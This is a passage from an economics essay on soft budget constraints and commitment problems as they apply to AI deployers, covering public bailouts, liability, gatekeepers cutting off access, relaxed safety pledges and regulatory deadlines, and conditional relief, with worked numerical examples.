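A government can end up in this position without being weak or corrupt. Suppose that in the 100-deployer example, refusing public relief after an accident would add $3 billion of further harm to the original $20 billion, because clinics would close and suppliers would go bankrupt. If the government could bind itself to refuse, and every deployer were fully liable, only the twenty with large gains would deploy. The group would gain $540 million a year, even allowing for the extra harm. If deployers instead expect enough relief that all 100 deploy, the group loses $200 million a year.

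Refusing relief is therefore a much better policy to announce. But once an accident has happened, deployers have already made their choices, and relief prevents $3 billion of harm. Most of the relief is a transfer from taxpayers to victims, so it costs society little. A government that cares about its citizens will pay, and deployers can predict this. This is a commitment problem, because the best policy to announce before an accident is no longer the best one to follow afterward.

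The same thing happens in ordinary lending, with no politics involved. In the model in *Credit and efficiency in centralized and decentralized economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995), a bank cannot tell good projects from poor ones at the start, and the poor ones later need a second loan. Suppose the bank has lent $1 million and a second $1 million would bring back $1.4 million. The bank loses $1 million if it stops and $0.6 million if it continues, so it continues, although it would not have made the first loan had it known the project was poor. Entrepreneurs who understand this bring the bank their poor projects. Dewatripont and Maskin call softness "normal" and ask what could harden the constraint.

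They propose dividing credit among several lenders. If the first lender has no money left, a newcomer has to make the second loan and will want a share of the proceeds. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the project well, so refinancing becomes less profitable and the threat to stop lending becomes believable. But divided lenders favour quick returns too much, so some good but slow projects go unfunded.

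*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) surveys the research that followed, which has spread from socialist firms to banks and local governments. The basic finding is that rescuing an organization can make sense once it is in trouble, but expecting a rescue reduces its effort to avoid trouble.

### Which failures do governments rescue?

Local governments are a useful comparison for AI deployers because their failures harm their neighbours. *Externalities and Bailouts* (Wildasin, 1997) models localities that provide a service such as vaccination, which benefits their own residents and, to some extent, everyone else. The central government subsidises the service at a rate that would lead each locality to provide the right amount. But the central government moves last. If a locality provides almost nothing, the central government can pay for the service itself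 with money meant for national projects. It does this for the sake of people elsewhere, so it ignores what the service is worth to the locality's own residents.

In this model, a locality gets help only after a large drop in the service it provides, so a locality that wants a rescue may do best to let the service collapse. But rescued residents get less of the service than they would have chosen for themselves, which is enough to deter many localities from provoking a rescue they could get.

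Wildasin simulated a country in which it is best to spend 10% of income on the local service, and varied how much the service matters to neighbours and to residents.

| Effect on neighbours | Smallest locality that could get a rescue | Smallest locality that would gain by provoking one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 34% of the population | None, up to half the population |
| Medium | 21% | 34%, 41% or none, as residents value the service more |
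| Strong | 7% | 16% to 20%, as residents value the service more |

Larger localities can get rescued more easily because their failures do more harm elsewhere. The exact percentages depend on the preferences Wildasin assumed. If the general result is right, dividing a country into many small local governments makes their budget limits firmer, and the central government can supervise a few large localities closely while relying on simple subsidies for the rest, since rescuing a big city need not lead small towns to expect the same.

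Crivelli and Staal (2006), in *Size and Soft Budget Constraints*, find the reverse. In their model, the cost of a rescue grows with a district's population, but neighbours' gain from its service does not. If a service costs $500 per resident and is worth $50 to each person outside the district, providing it to a district with 1% of the population costs each person in the country $5, so a rescue is worthwhile. For a district with 40% of the population, it costs each person $200, so a rescue is not worthwhile. Small districts also have more to gain from a rescue, because they have fewer residents to share fixed costs such as an administration. Crivelli and Staal report that small districts are more likely to be rescued even when the effect on neighbours grows with a district's size.

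Crivelli and Staal also cite several real rescues of small places. In 1992 Germany's federal court supported claims for help from Bremen and Saarland, the two smallest states by population. Between 1974 and 1992 Sweden's government could make special payments to municipalities in trouble, and smaller and less densely populated municipalities received more rescues. Crivelli and Staal also point out that Philadelphia's residents mostly paid for the city's 1990 crisis themselves, through reduced services, an extra sales tax and a wage freeze for city workers. That makes Philadelphia a weaker example of a large city that was too big to fail, though Wildasin uses it as an example of state intervention.

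Political influence may explain some of these cases better than size does. *Institutionalized Bailouts and Fiscal Policy*, a study in the journal Kyklos, compares German states, which have different numbers of votes per citizen in the upper chamber of parliament. States with more votes per citizen have higher deficits and debts, receive more rescue money and spend it less efficiently. Small states have the most votes per citizen, so this fits Crivelli and Staal's evidence but suggests a different cause.

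For AI, the disagreement means we probably can't predict from a deployer's size whether a government will rescue it. A government might help a large company because its failure would hurt millions of people, or a small one because helping it is cheap. Thousands of small deployers could also fail together if they all used the same faulty model. The comparison with local governments is imperfect, because a government can close a company and compensate its victims but can hardly close a local government such as Bremen's.

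### When deployers expect the public to share the bill

Now suppose that all 100 deployers are fully liable and able to pay, but expect the public to cover 60% of any bill. Each expects to pay $8 million a year instead of $20 million, so the eighty that gain only $10 million deploy again and come out $2 million ahead. After paying their share, the deployers together make $1 billion a year, while the public pays $1.2 billion on average. Society therefore loses $200 million a year, the same as with no liability. The result is also the same if each deployer thinks there is a 60% chance that the public will pay everything. The eighty will deploy whenever they expect the public to cover more than half of the bill.

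Precautions reduce the loss that expected public cover causes. A deployer that expects 60% public cover still saves $4 million in expected liability by buying the $1 million monitoring that halves the risk, so all 100 buy it. The group then gains $700 million a year, compared with $780 million if deployers expected no help. But with monitoring available, the eighty return as soon as they expect the public to cover more than 10%. If deployers expect more than 90%, none of them buys monitoring.

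Public relief for victims makes a deployer less careful only if it lowers what the deployer pays. If the government compensates victims and then recovers the money from the deployer, the deployer has as much reason to be careful as before. A deployer with $1 billion that causes $20 billion of damage loses everything whether or not the public compensates its victims, so it becomes less careful only if it expects to be rescued itself.

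Trout applies this argument to frontier AI under the name charity hazard, which means taking too little care because of expected public help after a disaster. Trout thinks this happens only if an AI disaster would be large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the industry too important to let it fail. Trout regards the first condition as met until somebody can rule out the catastrophes that experts describe, and the second as increasingly likely to be met, because American administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to the economy and national security. The help could be a bailout, but it could also be emergency services that the company doesn't pay for, or cheap loans and government contracts afterwards.

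There are also reasons to expect less charity hazard than this. Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and found that public help was quite limited. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but the government seems to have recovered its costs. A disaster could also turn the public against the industry and bring developers strict regulation instead of help, and a company that expects this has little reason to count on a rescue. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, although it depended on them for electricity.

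Governments can reduce the problem by charging for their help in advance, but they are bad at setting the price. The American programme that backs insurers against terrorism charges flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful than similar programmes have in other rich countries. Yet Trout argues that this programme and the nuclear scheme led private companies to take on more insurance than they otherwise would have, because the government's share was explicit and predictable. Trout also notes that the government could not pay for an existential disaster either, so no deployer could reasonably expect a rescue.

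### Access that other people depend on

Suppose a company runs record-keeping agents for forty hospitals on a developer's hosted model. Its access terms require safety checks that cost $1 million a year. The company skips them, which adds $20 million to the damage it is expected to cause over the next year. The developer finds out and could close the account, but the hospitals would lose $50 million while they found a replacement. Anyone who weighs only what happens from now on will leave the account open. The company can foresee this, so it skips the checks. If it had been certain of losing access, it would have paid the $1 million.

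The developer has its own reasons to hesitate before cutting off a customer, since it would lose the fees and might be blamed for cancelled operations. A minister who could order the cut-off would also face angry patients. A few providers serve most AI deployments, so many organisations would probably find it hard to switch quickly.

This argument is an inference from research on lending and local governments, and there is little evidence yet on how AI gatekeepers behave. In one respect, their position may be worse than the central government's in Wildasin's model. A rescued locality in that model loses control of its service, which deters many localities, whereas a deployer that keeps its access despite breaking the rules may lose nothing.

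Gatekeepers do sometimes cut off important customers, as Anthropic did after the US directive of June 2026. Japan's reactors are another example. In both cases officials acted out of alarm about a serious danger. A missed safety check causes no such alarm, so gatekeepers will probably find routine breaches the hardest to punish.

### Limits that have given way

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a commitment problem, because a promise to pause is easy to make but hard to keep, especially when rivals are close behind. It is not quite a soft budget constraint, since nobody was covering Anthropic's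 losses.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because one company's pause may do little to reduce the danger if rivals carry on. A narrow promise is also worth more than a broad one if the company would keep only the narrow one. However, Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and a rule is only slightly more binding than no rule when the company that has to follow it decides the exceptions.

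The European Union has also relaxed a limit by delaying the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and enforcing the original date would have punished them for something they did not control. The same law also tightened the rules by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

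Even a justified postponement can make the next deadline less believable. Suppose a firm would spend $2 million to comply on time and lose $5 million if it were unprepared when the rules applied. It will prepare only if it thinks the deadline has more than a 40% chance of holding. If one postponement lowers its estimate to a third, it will wait. When many firms wait, officials will find the industry unprepared and have a good reason to postpone again. Firms that prepared early for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors have so far saved.

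Some voluntary limits have held, including OpenAI's training pause, its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights. In each case the company acted before outside customers depended on the product. These few cases can't prove much, but they fit the theory's implication that a limit is easiest to keep before anyone relies on what it would take away.

### Rules and enforcers that do not bend

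One way to make a limit hold is to decide before a crisis what will happen. A customer's access could expire every three months unless it passes a check. The hospitals' supplier would then lose access if it failed, unless someone decided, on the record, to spare it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, orders against a dangerous model would lapse unless the Secretary of Commerce acted again. That protects developers from abuse of power, but it lets restrictions end without anyone deciding to end them.

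Automatic rules lead to mistakes. If a developer checked 2,000 approved organisations every quarter and wrongly failed 1% of the sound ones each time, it would cut off about 80 of them a year. A short grace period and a quick appeal would reduce the harm, although a long grace period would let the limit give way again. Whoever sets an automatic rule can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge. A rule is harder to abandon if changes take effect only after a year's notice or need an outside body's consent.

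An equivalent rule for public money would fix in advance how much relief a company can receive. *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* (Guo, 2025) models a province that gives each town an ordinary grant and may add a rescue later. The province does not know exactly how needy each town is. If a rescue of size *x* costs the province α*x* + κ*x*²/2, the best cap on a town's rescue is (*wh* − α)/κ, or zero if that is negative. Here *h* is the density of towns at the town's level of need divided by the share of towns that are at least as needy. The weight *w* is larger when ordinary grants are expensive for the province and when towns value rescue money highly compared with grants. The best policy is to allow no rescues when α, the cost of the first dollar, is at least the highest value of *wh*.

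If the province instead decides after the event, it tends to pay more when the town's shortfall is larger. An ordinary grant then partly replaces rescue money the town would have received anyway, so towns value grants less and *w* rises. Suppose *w* is 1 under a fixed rule, *h* is never above 1 and α is 1.2. The province should then offer no rescues. If officials instead cover half of each extra dollar of shortfall in 60% of cases, *w* rises to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and *wh* can exceed α. In Guo's framework, discretion alone can therefore lead a province that should never rescue anyone to do so. This applies to AI companies only by analogy, but it is a good argument for writing the rules on relief before the first disaster.

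Another approach is to give the decision to a body that loses nothing by enforcing the rule. A developer that wants a customer's fees has a reason not to enforce it, and so does a minister before an election. But independence alone does not make an enforcer strict. The German court that backed Bremen and Saarland was independent, and it relied on a constitutional principle that living conditions should be uniform across the country. The body's instructions matter as much as its independence. A body asked to decide whether a deployer broke the rules can be strict, but one told to weigh the effects on patients will be tempted to give way, as the minister is.

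### Smaller penalties and spare suppliers

Gatekeepers are more likely to carry out a threat that does little harm to bystanders. In the hospital example, closing the account would cost the hospitals $50 million, but a $3 million surcharge on the supplier would cost them little. If the developer catches skipped checks half the time, skipping them saves the supplier $1 million but brings an expected surcharge of $1.5 million, so the supplier does the checks. The developer could escalate by slowing the account, barring new customers and finally withdrawing access. It should not keep the surcharge, because it would profit from finding breaches.

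The American nuclear industry has a ladder of sanctions of this kind. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations grades each plant and relies mostly on pressure from other operators. Its inspections also affect the premiums charged by the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the institute. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. If all else fails, the regulator can revoke a plant's licence. According to research cited by Trout, the industry's self-regulation depends on this constant threat of stricter measures. Such a ladder would not work on anonymous deployers.

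The threat to close an account is more believable when customers have spare suppliers. If the hospitals could switch for $5 million instead of $50 million, closing the account would be worthwhile, because it would prevent $20 million of expected damage. Hospitals could keep their records in a format that other suppliers can read, test a second system every year, and practise working without either. Dividing credit among lenders also makes the threat to stop lending believable, because no single relationship is then too valuable to end.

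Whether a limit holds depends on who can find a substitute. The limit becomes firmer if the hospitals can switch to a careful supplier, but it disappears if the careless supplier can move to another developer or download an open-weight model. More competition among gatekeepers tends to produce both effects. Requiring developers to ask new customers why they left their last developer would help keep the first effect without the second.

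### Help that comes with conditions

A government that is going to rescue someone anyway can still attach conditions. After New York City's 1975 debt crisis, an Emergency Financial Control Board could reject the city's budgets, borrowing and wage contracts. Brazil's 1997 debt relief for its states limited their spending on staff and investment. Kaiser (2008), in *Restricted Bailouts and the Commitment Problem in Federations*, asks whether such conditions solve the commitment problem.

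In Kaiser's model, two regions can each raise money by taxing residents or by cutting waste, and the central government then tops up their budgets. If the centre sets no conditions on its aid, each region counts only half the benefit of an extra dollar it raises, because the centre responds by reducing its aid, so both regions tax and save too little. If the centre refuses all aid, the regions tax and save too much to make up for help that would have been worthwhile. The regions reach the best outcome if the centre can dictate both the tax rate and the savings. If it can dictate only one, the result may be worse than with no conditions, because the regions cut back even further on the other.

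The same thing can happen with AI precautions. Suppose deployers in the 100-deployer example expect the public to cover 90% of any damage, so each bears $2 million of its $20 million in expected damage. Monitoring costs $1 million a year and halves the risk. Having staff review the agents' actions also costs $1 million and removes 60% of the risk.

| Condition for relief | What the deployer buys | Expected damage per deployer | Damage plus cost of precautions |
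|---|---|---|---|
| None | Staff review | $8m | $9m |
| Monitoring | Monitoring | $10m | $11m |
| Monitoring and staff review | Both | $4m | $6m |

Without conditions on relief, the deployer chooses staff review because it is better value. If the government requires monitoring, the deployer's remaining share of the damage falls to $1 million. Staff review would save it only another $0.6 million, so it drops the review and the risk rises. A government that conditions relief on one visible precaution, such as a certificate or a logging system, could therefore make deployers less safe overall. This is an inference, since Kaiser's result is about taxes and public spending, but it requires only that the deployer can cut back on precautions nobody checks.

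Kaiser also explains that a threat to help only those who behaved well beforehand is not credible, because the government will want to help the others too once they are in trouble. A rule that anyone who accepts help must then follow the government's instructions is easier to enforce, because the government gains from imposing it when it gives the help. For AI, this favours a law that puts any rescued company under an outside administrator who controls its safeguards and the scale of its deployment. Kaiser assumes that a constitutional law gives the central government this right whenever it pays out, because a region could otherwise take the money and refuse the conditions. A government would also need legal power over AI companies before an accident, because a company that knows it will be rescued has no reason to accept outside control afterwards.
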